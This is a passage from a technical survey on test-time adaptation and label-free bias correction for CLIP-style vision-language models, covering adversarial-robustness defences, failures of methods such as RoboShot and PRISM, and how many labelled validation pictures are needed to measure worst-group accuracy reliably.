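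Work from 2026 mostly accepts the findings on confidence and tries to fix the overconfidence. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) traces it to the objective, which rewards confidence on the altered copies and does not tie the result to the model's original prediction. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) cites the re-evaluation as the reason for its work on calibrating adapted models. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises the assumption that the top prediction is right and proposes continuing to consider other plausible classes. It also finds that classes CLIP is already biased towards can come to dominate the predictions over a long stream.

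*Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared its own method and eight earlier episodic ones with plain CLIP and reported noticeable gains for all of them. This more favourable result is compatible with the re-evaluation, which also found gains over plain CLIP on the ImageNet family but found that methods had barely improved since TPT.

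### Deliberately altered pictures

An attacker can make CLIP fail almost every time by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adapts prompt tuning to defend against this. It makes the prediction for each copy of a picture confident separately, rather than pulling the copies towards an average that the attack has distorted, and then takes a vote that gives outlying copies less weight. On eight datasets with ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 2.4% to 45.8% and left accuracy on ordinary pictures at about 53%. Combining the copies' predictions without tuning reached 41.3%. R-TPT is slow, taking 916 seconds per 1,000 pictures in *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), against 3.6 for plain CLIP. Its accuracy also varies with the test, and *ATAC* measured 33.1% on attacked pictures from 13 datasets with ViT-B/32. *Towards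 Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports 5 points more than R-TPT on the same model, but *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that existing defences without training degrade sharply as attacks get stronger.

These figures mostly come from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT on pictures altered to fool plain CLIP, and assumed that the attacker had "no idea" what the user had added. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard test and defends it as realistic, because attackers can download CLIP but may not know how someone has deployed it. However, the test can overstate how robust a defence is. Su and Balogh's own method, ATAC, estimates how an attack has moved the embedding and reverses the movement. It scored 80.9% on altered pictures, although plain CLIP gets only 62.6% of the unaltered ones right. This is probably because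 the attacker uses the true class to move the embedding away from that class, so reversing the movement points back to it. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in such attacks, and report that it keeps "nontrivial robustness" against attacks designed around it. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) warns that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them, so R-TPT's 45.8% doesn't show that it protects against an attacker who knows it is in use.

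## When a correction without labels does harm

RoboShot sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy even in its inventors' own tests. Ye and colleagues tested RoboShot and TIE*, which shifts each picture according to the background CLIP detects, on five models and four datasets. RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy in 4 of the 20 tests, and TIE* lowered it in 7. The largest drop was with AltCLIP on CelebA, where TIE* reduced worst-group accuracy from 80.2% to 48.6%.

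RoboShot also lost accuracy on less familiar tasks in tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, who developed DAT. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 44.8% to 32.8% on COVID-19 X-rays and from 18.1% to 10.9% on the satellite images of FMoW. The X-ray test set is so small that a handful of images could account for the drop there. FMoW is much larger, and RoboShot's average accuracy on it fell too, from 26.0% to 19.8%. The calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues did not lower worst-group accuracy on either dataset, but it cut average accuracy on the X-rays from 61.8% to 51.7%.

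### Two misleading cues at once

In October 2026, Mertia and colleagues tested several corrections on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both mislead the model, and on Waterbirds, BAR and BFFHQ, which each have one misleading cue. BAR shows six actions, each usually in a typical place. BFFHQ contains portraits to sort by age, and the misleading cue is another demographic trait.

After each correction, they classified the pictures both with the usual zero-shot rule and with a linear probe trained on the corrected embeddings. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

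| Dataset and classifier | Uncorrected | RoboShot | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| UrbanCars, linear probe | 38.7% | 8.1% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| BAR, zero-shot | 74.7% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 76.1% |
| BAR, linear probe | 70.4% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 81.7% |
| BFFHQ, zero-shot | 37.6% | 2.8% | 39.2% | 87.6% |
| BFFHQ, linear probe | 78.0% | 56.0% | 57.2% | 83.2% |
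| Waterbirds, zero-shot | 39.6% | 41.9% | 53.4% | 67.9% |
| Waterbirds, linear probe | 73.7% | 63.6% | 70.6% | 64.8% |

(For BAR and BFFHQ, the linear probes come from the most skewed training sets, in which only 1% and 0.5% of the pictures go against the spurious cue.)

Mertia and colleagues emphasize the second row. The published percentages fit a test set with 62 pictures in each of the eight UrbanCars groups, so in the worst group the probe classified 24 pictures correctly without a correction, 5 after RoboShot and 2 after PRISM. Overall accuracy also fell, from 81.2% to 72.4% with RoboShot and 61.5% with PRISM, so the corrections reduced average accuracy without improving robustness.

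However, the 38.7% comes from a classifier trained on class labels. Someone without labels can't train that classifier, so the first row is the relevant one for them. In that row, the uncorrected model got no pictures right in the worst group, PRISM got one right, and PRISM-mini got four. RoboShot still got none right, although it raised the worst accuracy on pictures with a conflicting background from 4.0% to 13.7%. None of the three corrections did harm, though they helped only a little or not at all.

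The zero-shot baseline is also suspiciously weak, since its overall accuracy of 50.0% is what guessing between two classes would give. Sarridis and colleagues got 29.6% accuracy in the worst group from a smaller CLIP model with vehicle types such as "sedan" as class names. Better class names might therefore have helped more than any correction in the first row.

SEM, a 2026 correction that names no cue, did much better on UrbanCars. It breaks the prompt embeddings into many small components and suppresses those that respond about as much to unrelated captions as to the class names. Mertia and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy at 61.3% under the zero-shot rule, well above the uncorrected linear probe. They tuned every competing method and reported each one's best configuration, so a user without labels might not match that figure. On BAR, SEM lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.7%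 to 66.2%.

RoboShot's failure on BAR is harder to excuse, because BAR has a single cue and the uncorrected zero-shot model was already good. Overall accuracy fell from 96.5% to 24.1%, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six actions. PRISM, by contrast, improved on the zero-shot baseline on all four datasets, and by 50 points on BFFHQ. The re-test may understate PRISM's performance, since PRISM's developers reported 84.2% on Waterbirds with a slightly different version of the same CLIP model.

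### When nobody can name the cue

RoboShot and PRISM both depend on a language model that is given only the task and its class names. The model can predict from general knowledge that city cars usually appear in cities. But it can't predict the hydrants and cows beside the cars in UrbanCars, because the dataset's makers pasted them there.

Mertia and colleagues gave PRISM and PRISM-mini the two true cues to measure how much this matters. PRISM received descriptions of all eight combinations, including a city car on a downtown street with a cow grazing by the kerb. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after correction.

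| Method and classifier | Cues from a language model | True cues |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, zero-shot | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| PRISM, linear probe | 3.2% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini, zero-shot | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| PRISM-mini, linear probe | 11.3% | 21.0% |

The wrong names were therefore a large part of the problem. PRISM gains 29 points when a user without labels knows the true cues. But with a linear probe, both methods still do worse than no correction (38.7%), so the way they remove the cues must also do damage.

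A human expert can also name the wrong cue. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, point out that a model may not use the attribute people annotate, because which attributes it relies on depends on its architecture and even on its random starting weights. Removing the annotated attribute would then reduce accuracy somewhat and leave the model still relying on a different cue.

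### When the cue overlaps with the class

Removing a spurious direction also removes whatever part of the class direction lies along it. If the cosine between the two is $c$, the class direction keeps a share of its length equal to

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

At $c=0.3$ it keeps 95%, and at $c=0.9$ only 44%.

Correlated data create such an overlap even when the true directions are at right angles. Suppose each picture has a class coordinate $y$ (1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds) and a background coordinate $a$ (1 for water, −1 for land), and the two agree in 95% of pictures. One estimate of the background direction is the average picture with a water background minus the average picture with a land background. These averages differ by 2 in the background coordinate, but also by 1.8 in the class coordinate, because nearly all the pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds. The estimated direction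 therefore contains almost as much class as background.

The signal that remains after the removal is proportional to $y-0.9a$. Its size is 1.9 when the bird and the background conflict, but only 0.1 when they agree, as they do in 95% of pictures. The sign is still right every time, but a little noise can now reverse the answer on pictures where the bird and the background agree.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the same mechanism for trained classifiers. When class and cue are correlated in the data, a classifier trained to detect the cue also relies on features of the class, so projecting out the classifier's direction hurts the main task. Directions taken from text are not computed from the task's images, but CLIP learned its text embeddings from web data with similar correlations. This probably explains why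 Adila and colleagues could hardly tell ALIGN's harmful directions from its helpful ones on Waterbirds.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) derives a projection that avoids some of this damage. It removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute, but leaves the covariance between the embeddings and the class unchanged. Computing that covariance requires class labels. The paper also proves that this refinement makes no difference when a new linear probe is then trained without a penalty on large weights, because any two projections that delete the same directions lead such a probe to the same predictions. Deleting directions can stop a probe from using a shortcut, but it can never give the probe new information about the class.

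### When two cues overlap

Mertia and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.58 between the text directions for the background and the second object in UrbanCars. By the formula above, removing one direction leaves about 81% of the other's length. They suggest that the classifier then relies on what remains of the other direction instead, so fixing one bias makes the other worse.

Removing one cue but leaving another can do harm. Suppose an image shows a city car on a farm track beside a fire hydrant. The car adds 0.2 to the score for "city car", the hydrant adds 0.4, and the farm track subtracts 0.5. The total is 0.1, which is positive, so the model classifies the image correctly. Removing the hydrant's contribution lowers the total to −0.3 and causes an error, because the hydrant was compensating for the track.

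But the overlap doesn't explain the failures with the true cues. If the two directions were at right angles, removing one would leave all of the other instead of 81%. In the runs with true cues, PRISM-mini received both cues, and its projection deletes both directions completely, whatever the angle between them. It still reached only 21.0% with a linear probe. More likely, the text directions miss part of how the cues appear in pictures, or removing them also removes class information, as Mertia and colleagues suggest.

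When two directions overlap, subtracting one and then the other doesn't fully remove both. Suppose an embedding has a component of 1 along each of two directions whose cosine is 0.58. Subtracting the first direction brings the component along it to 0, but subtracting the second then changes that component to −0.24. RoboShot avoids this by making its directions orthogonal beforehand.

### Separating similar pairs instead of naming a cue

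Mertia and colleagues also propose a method that requires no description of the cue. It starts from pairs of training pictures that belong to different classes but have very similar embeddings. A city car and a country car have similar CLIP embeddings mainly when they share a setting. From 16 million cross-class pairs in UrbanCars, the method selected the 986 most similar. Of these, 94.8% shared the background, the object or both, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs.

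The method then trains a matrix $W$ that pushes these pairs apart. To keep each class together, it also pulls in pairs from the same class with unusually low similarity. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$, $\mathcal P$ the set of pairs to push apart and $\mathcal Q$ the set to pull together, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

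The margins $m_{\text{push}}$ and $m_{\text{pull}}$ stop training from moving a pair further than necessary. In one set of runs, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 83.9% with both sums, 48.4% with pushing alone and 6.5% with pulling alone.

The method averaged 81.2% accuracy over three runs in the worst UrbanCars group, both with a linear probe and with the zero-shot rule. The zero-shot figure seems less reliable because the appendix gives 66.1% for a single run, far outside the reported spread of about 2 points.

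Mertia and colleagues' method needs no bias information, but it does need a class label for every training picture and a validation set for choosing the similarity thresholds and margins. It also needs some training pictures that go against the cue, since every useful pair contains one. Its 20-point lead over SEM therefore comes partly from labels. Using a different frozen model can achieve as much. A linear probe on DINOv3, a model trained on images alone, reached 80.6% accuracy in the worst group with no correction, and the method raised that only to 83.9%.

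### Why no label-free rule is always right

Better directions and better language models could prevent many of these failures, but not all of them. Two people might use the same CLIP model to sort the same photographs into "city cars" and "country cars", one by the type of vehicle and the other by where it stands. Any rule that uses only the photographs, the model and the class names gives both people the same answers.

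For a sedan on a farm track, the two people disagree about the right answer, so whatever the rule predicts is right for one of them and wrong for the other. Over all such conflicting pictures, the accuracy of a classifier $f$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{type}}(f)+\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{place}}(f)=1$$

Accuracy on these pictures is 50% or less for at least one of the two people. A correction that raises accuracy by 20 points for one person lowers it by exactly 20 points for the other. Using a statistic of the unlabelled pictures to choose the correction doesn't help, because the statistic is the same for both people.

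Label-free corrections can still be useful, since most people who ask for city cars probably do mean the vehicle. But a correction works because a person or a language model has guessed correctly what the classes mean. Guessing is harder in some tasks, such as FMoW, where the world region could be a distraction or real evidence about what a building is.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a related result that is stronger in one respect, because it applies even when the learner has class labels but no record of which environment (a set of data collected under the same conditions) each example came from. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, and spurious otherwise.

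In their example, there are two yes-or-no features and a label. In one world, feature 1 agrees with the label in 75% of cases in every environment, while feature 2 agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second world, feature 2 agrees with the label in 85% of cases in every environment, while feature 1 agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling two equally large environments gives the same data in both worlds. Both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases, and the other combinations also occur equally often in the two worlds. No learner can therefore determine from the pooled data alone which feature will remain reliable.

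Lin and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. In one version the reliable feature was the digit's shape, and in the other it was the colour. In the test data, the unreliable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training method | Knows the environments | Shape reliable | Colour reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
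| LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments from a model's errors | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which looks for features that work in all environments | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method that was not given the environments failed in one version. Someone who tested only the version in which shape is reliable would think EIIL solves the problem.

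Outside knowledge can settle which features are reliable and which are spurious. A clear definition of the classes does this directly, as does a single correctly labelled picture of a sedan on a farm track. Lin and colleagues also study information that often comes with a picture, such as its time and place, and give two conditions for using it to tell the features apart. First, once the reliable features are known, the extra information must not help predict the class any further. Second, for every spurious feature, some way of dividing the data by this information must change how the feature relates to the class.

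The conditions matter in practice. With ordinary training, a model that learned to recognise land cover from satellite data of other regions was 58.3% accurate in Africa. The method of Lin and colleagues reached 66.1% using each example's location, but 62.5% using climate data, which partly reveal the land cover and so break the first condition. Their method still trains on class labels, so time and place alone aren't enough for someone who has no labels.

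### Warning signs without labels

A user without labels can still notice some failures. The simplest check is to measure the share of predictions that a correction changes, because accuracy can't rise or fall by more than that share. On BAR, RoboShot lowered overall accuracy by 72 points, so it must have changed at least 72% of the predictions. Such a large change to a model that usually works well is a reason to suspect the correction. A small number of changes is only partly reassuring, since they may all fall in one rare group.

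Another check is to run the same correction with two language models or two wordings of the cue. Wherever the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of the pictures, one version must be wrong on at least 15% of them. This check is worthwhile because PRISM's results on CelebA depended heavily on the language model.

Knowing the rough class frequencies also helps. If about a quarter of the birds at a site are waterbirds and the corrected model labels 60% of the pictures "waterbird", at least about 35% of its answers are wrong.

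Before correcting any picture, one can also compute the cosine between each spurious direction and the difference between the class prompts. A high value is a sign that removing the direction will also remove part of what separates the classes. It doesn't prove harm, because the prompts may contain the background, which the correction is meant to remove.

None of these checks can show that a correction has worked. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about how the data have shifted, even if they know the original labelled distribution completely. The example of the two people sorting cars shows why, since the same predictions on the same pictures have a different accuracy for each person.

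### Correcting only some inputs

Much of the harm comes from correcting inputs that didn't need it. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes deciding separately for each query whether to apply a correction. It addresses demographic bias in image search, where a query such as "a photo of a doctor" may return mostly men.

For a query $q$, the method finds the best-matching picture $y^*$ and compares two similarities. One is between the picture and the query, and the other is the average similarity between the picture and a set $A$ of demographic descriptions. It corrects for bias only if

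$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02$$

In an example with invented numbers, the best picture for "a photo of a doctor" has a similarity of 0.25 to the query and an average similarity of 0.24 to the demographic descriptions. The difference is 0.01, so the method applies the correction. For "a photo of a lighthouse", the similarities might be 0.29 and 0.14, and the method doesn't apply the correction because the difference is 0.15.

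Han and colleagues measured bias by how strongly one group was over-represented among the top 1,000 results, where 0 means a balanced list. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the correction reduced gender bias on the FairFace portraits from 0.218 to 0.080 but barely changed age bias, which went from 0.657 to 0.641. It also raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 70.4%, while three methods that apply the same correction to every query lowered it.

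The gate probably doesn't account for all of the gain in accuracy. For every query, the method briefly retrains one of CLIP's encoders, using scores from the larger ViT-L/14 as a guide, and then resets it. Some of the gain may come from the smaller model learning from the larger one. This retraining also means the model isn't frozen, and the correction needs more than class names because it uses average embeddings from a labelled set of faces.

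Models that generate text from pictures represent each picture as many vectors, called tokens, so a correction can treat each token differently. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that only a few tokens, such as those for a face or clothing, carry much demographic information, and that projecting all tokens alike damages the others. Their method corrects tokens more strongly when they have a large component along the demographic directions. It had the lowest average bias of the compared methods on all four models tested, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within 0.6 points of the uncorrected model's. Some older projections designed for CLIP did worse than no correction. Sun and colleagues found the demographic directions using matched photographs that differ only in a person's apparent race or gender. Few users have such photographs for other kinds of cue.

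*MAGIC* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects inputs by the margin, the gap between the scores of the two best answers. The method is for models that answer questions about pictures from patterns learned in training rather than from the picture itself, and it corrects only answers with a small margin. If a correction changes no score by more than $B$, it changes the gap between two answers by at most $2B$, so it can't alter an answer with a margin wider than that. This bound doesn't cover the method's main step, which replaces the scores entirely, so Gu and colleagues use measurements to justify correcting only small-margin answers. When they corrected every answer, the correction helped on biased questions over a wide range of margins, but on ordinary questions it started to do harm at fairly small margins.

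With the gate, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 14.5% to 33.1% on questions chosen for bias or instability, and from 80.6% to 81.1% on the full datasets. Gu and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data. Relying on the margin is also risky on Waterbirds, where CLIP can be confidently wrong, because a gate that skips confident answers would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

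## What a small labelled validation set buys

With a few labelled pictures, researchers can answer questions that no check on unlabelled pictures can settle. Even without training a classifier, they can measure how badly the model fails, decide whether to apply a particular correction, or choose a correction's settings. Ten labels can be enough to reveal a disastrous correction, but measuring worst-group accuracy precisely can take thousands.

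### Measuring the worst group

The Waterbirds validation split has 1,199 pictures. *Mind the GAP* lists 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so 100 random pictures include only about 11 waterbirds on land. If a model gets 6 of those 11 right, its measured accuracy on that group is 55%, but its true accuracy could be very different.

The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ pictures, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

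$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 6 out of 11, the Wilson interval runs from 28% to 79%. The more familiar Wald interval, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable in small groups. If the model got all 11 right, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 74%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance by subgroup, uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and lets the user set a minimum group size. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a similar weakness in Wald intervals for the difference in how well two medical models separate patients with and without a condition. In its simulations, the error rates were far from their theoretical values for small subgroups and came closer from about 200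 patients.

To plan how many pictures to label, one can turn the Wald formula around. A margin of $m$ either way takes

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

pictures from the group. At an accuracy of 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, that is about 96 pictures for a margin of 10 points and 384 for 5 points. The table shows roughly how many pictures someone would have to label to find that many from the smallest group.

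| Source of the pictures | Share in the smallest group | For a 10-point margin | For a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds validation split, at random | 11.1% | 870 | 3,460 |
| Waterbirds training set, at random | 1.2% | 8,200 | 32,900 |
| CelebA validation split, at random | 0.9% | 10,500 | 41,900 |
| Equal numbers from four groups | 25% | 384 | 1,536 |

The first row is unusually favourable because, as *ExMap* (2024) points out, the validation split is more balanced than the training set. Someone who labels pictures as they come in will probably be closer to the second and third rows. A random sample of 100 pictures from the CelebA validation split has about a 40% chance of including no blond men.

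Sampling by group saves most of this work, but it requires knowing each picture's group before drawing the sample. Existing records may already give the class, leaving only the background to check. In a collection like the Waterbirds training set, where 5% of the waterbirds are on land, one could find 96 waterbirds on land by checking the backgrounds of about 1,900 waterbirds, which takes no knowledge of birds. Using CLIP's own predictions to find the group would bias the measurement, because it would exclude the waterbirds that CLIP misclassifies, which are the errors one wants to count.

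### Why the minimum comes out too low

If a model is 80% accurate in each of four groups and is tested on 25 pictures from each, the four measured accuracies will differ by chance, and the lowest will average about 72%. Even with 384 pictures per group, the lowest will average about 78%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) showed, in theory and on data, that common measures of the gaps between groups also exaggerate those gaps because they ignore sampling error.

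*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) measured how often a set of suggested labels contains the right one, using a method designed to reach 90% in every group. The average over the four groups was 90.2%, but the lowest group was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the average, about what chance alone would produce.

This bias is small when one group is far worse than the rest, because the same group then comes last nearly every time. It grows as the groups' results become more similar, so it understates the benefit of a successful correction. Naming the suspect group in advance avoids the bias, as does finding the worst group on half of the pictures and measuring it on the other half.

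Another option is to report an interval for every group, widened to account for the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) combines Wilson intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With four groups, $z$ rises from 1.96 to 2.50, and the interval for 6 out of 11 widens to between 23% and 83%.

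### Deciding whether to apply a correction

Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer labels than measuring either one precisely, if both classify the same pictures. Suppose the uncorrected model gets 50 of a group's 100 labelled pictures right and the corrected model gets 60. If the two scores came from different sets of pictures, the 10-point gain would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the correction might have had no effect.

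On the same pictures, much of the chance variation cancels out, since both versions face the same easy and hard cases. If $b$ pictures change from wrong to right and $c$ from right to wrong, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac1n\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 12 pictures corrected and 2 spoiled, the gain is still 10 points, but the margin shrinks to about 7.

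For very small samples, it is safer to count the answers that the correction changes. If the correction made no real difference, each change would be as likely to help as to hurt. Five changes would then all go the same way by chance in about 6% of cases, and six in about 3%. To meet the usual 5% standard, a correction therefore has to change at least six answers in a group, all for the better. In a group of 11 waterbirds on land, that is more than half the answers.

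Only the pictures on which the original and corrected models disagree affect the comparison, so nobody needs to label the others. Suppose a correction changes 400 predictions out of 5,000, and someone labels a random 100 of those 400. If 70 went from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, overall accuracy has risen by about 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Labelling 100 pictures drawn at random from all 5,000 could not give a similar margin, because the correction would have changed the predictions for only about eight of them. The labels also show which groups gained and which lost, but calculating the size of a group's gain requires an estimate of how many pictures are in the group.

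Large failures are much easier to detect. On BAR, RoboShot reduced overall accuracy from 96.5% to 24.1%, and ten labels would have been enough to reject the correction. A model with 24.1% accuracy has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting eight or more of ten random pictures right, while a model with 96.5% accuracy will almost always do so.

### Letting labels choose the settings: label-free adaptation

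Adila and colleagues tested how much a small validation set could add to RoboShot. Their extension, label-free adaptation, replaces RoboShot's fixed formula with a matrix $\Pi$ that multiplies every picture's embedding. It learns $\Pi$ from unlabelled training pictures by minimising

$$L(\Pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\langle \Pi x,v_j\rangle-\frac1R\sum_{k=1}^{R}\langle \Pi x,u_k\rangle\Big]$$

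where the $v_j$ are the $S$ harmful directions from the language model and the $u_k$ are the $R$ helpful ones. Training starts from the matrix that best reproduces RoboShot's own corrected embeddings. Adila and colleagues ran it for up to 300 passes through the data with several learning rates and batch sizes, and kept the version that performed best on the validation set.

As published, this loss has no minimum, because training can always lower it by pushing the embeddings further from the harmful directions and towards the helpful ones. Its slope is also constant, apart from differences between batches. Every picture's embedding therefore moves along the same line, by an amount that depends on the picture's similarity to the average picture. With two classes, this is close to shifting the decision threshold by an amount that the validation labels determine.

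The table gives worst-group accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/32. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Dataset | RoboShot | Adaptation, 100 labels | Adaptation, all validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.5% | 53.6% ± 1.8 | 55.2% ± 0.8 |
| CelebA | 80.5% | 83.8% ± 1.2 | 83.4% ± 1.0 |
| PACS | 79.7% | 82.5% ± 2.2 | 84.3% ± 1.3 |
| VLCS | 25.0% | 37.4% ± 3.3 | 36.5% ± 5.0 |

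With 100 labels, worst-group accuracy rose on three datasets and fell slightly on Waterbirds. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.9 points on all four. Using the whole validation set made little further difference, even on CelebA, where that set has almost 20,000 pictures.

The gain on VLCS is nearly four times the spread between seeds, but that spread does not include the uncertainty from having few test pictures. Adila and colleagues tested PACS and VLCS on a random 20% of each. For this CLIP model, their percentages on the whole of VLCS are consistent with a worst group of 88 pictures. The test split would then have about 18 of them, and a gain of 12.4 points would be about two more pictures classified correctly. The smallest PACS group has 80 pictures and would have about 16 in the split, so the 2.8-point gain there is less than one picture.

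The evidence from CelebA is better but still weak. The smallest test group, blond men, has 180 pictures. If that was the worst group, the gain of 3.3 points corresponds to about six more correct answers, which would just meet the 5% standard if no answers in the group changed from right to wrong. A validation set of 100 pictures includes fewer than one blond man on average, so it can't have revealed much about this group. The labels probably helped by making it possible to pick a version that was better overall.

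### When choosing makes the model worse

The more versions you compare, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. Suppose 12 versions are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. On 25 labelled pictures, the best of them will score about 92% on average. Real versions of one correction share most of their errors, which reduces this effect, but the best version's validation score is still too high. An unbiased estimate of its accuracy requires labelled pictures that weren't used to choose it.

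For accuracy, there is a limit to how much a bad choice can cost. If someone tries $K$ versions on $n$ labelled examples and picks the one with the lowest error rate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate exceeds that of the best version by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}$$

With 100 labels and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 30 points for 2 versions and 45 points for 577. With 1,000 labels, it falls to 9 and 14 points, respectively. These are worst cases, but they show that the number of labels matters more than the number of versions. For a choice based on worst-group accuracy, $n$ is roughly the number of labels in the smallest group.

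The guarantee doesn't apply to measures without an upper limit, such as cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lawrence, Kalinsky and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained the last layer of a CLIP model, tried 577 combinations of settings, including the untouched zero-shot model, and chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set. With 32 or fewer shots (labelled examples, usually counted per class), the chosen model was worse on average than the zero-shot one, mostly because of a minority of very bad choices.

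Their remedy is to demand more evidence for versions that behave very differently from a trusted reference, here the zero-shot model. For each version $k$, they compute the difference between its loss and the reference's loss on every validation example. If $V_k$ is the variance of those differences and $M_k$ is the largest difference possible, the uncertainty is

$$\tau_k=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{V_k/n}+M_k/n\Big)$$

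The reference itself has $\tau=0$. The method adds $3\tau_k$ to each version's loss and takes the smallest result as a threshold. It then discards every version whose loss plus $\tau_k$ is above the threshold, and picks the lowest loss among the rest. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Version | Validation loss | $\tau$ | Loss + $3\tau$ | Loss + $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
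| A | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Ordinary selection would choose B. The threshold is 0.47, so the method discards both B and the zero-shot model and chooses A. On CIFAR-10, the method improved on the zero-shot model even with few shots. With 64 or more shots, it gave almost the same results as ordinary selection.

Lawrence and colleagues also used the method to choose among 40 prompts that asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, to count shapes in a picture. The method beat ordinary selection when the reference prompt was good and did worse when it was poor. This limits its use against spurious cues, where the zero-shot model may itself need fixing. Neither experiment measured worst-group accuracy.

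### Fewer group labels or more class labels

A group label takes extra work because someone has to record the background as well as the bird. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) tested the effect of having fewer of these labels. Their method, BAM, fine-tunes a whole network rather than correcting a frozen one, and gives extra weight to pictures that a deliberately biased first version gets wrong. But it uses group labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop training, as a user of a frozen model might.

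| Validation labels on Waterbirds | Approximate number of pictures | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class and background, whole set | 1,199 | 89.8% |
| Class and background, 20% | 240 | 89.1% |
| Class and background, 10% | 120 | 88.4% |
| Class and background, 5% | 60 | 86.2% |
| Class only, whole set | 1,199 | 89.1% |

With 5% of the validation set, the smallest group has only about seven images, yet performance drops by just 3.6 points, so the versions being compared were evidently all fairly good. The full set without background labels did better than the 5% and 10% sets with them, and matched the 20% set.

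BAM selects a model without background labels by choosing the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. If no two groups differ in accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$, then no two classes do either, so a large difference between classes proves that accuracy is unequal across groups.

A small difference in accuracy between the classes doesn't rule out a large gap between groups. Suppose a model gets every bird right on its usual background but only 40% right on the other one. If each class is split equally between the backgrounds, both classes score 70% and the difference is zero. A model that guesses by tossing a coin also has a difference of about zero, so the overall accuracy needs checking too. The group accuracies that Peng and colleagues measured for zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds work out to about 62% for landbirds and 77% for waterbirds. The classes are 15 points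 apart, while the gap between the best and worst groups is 60 points.

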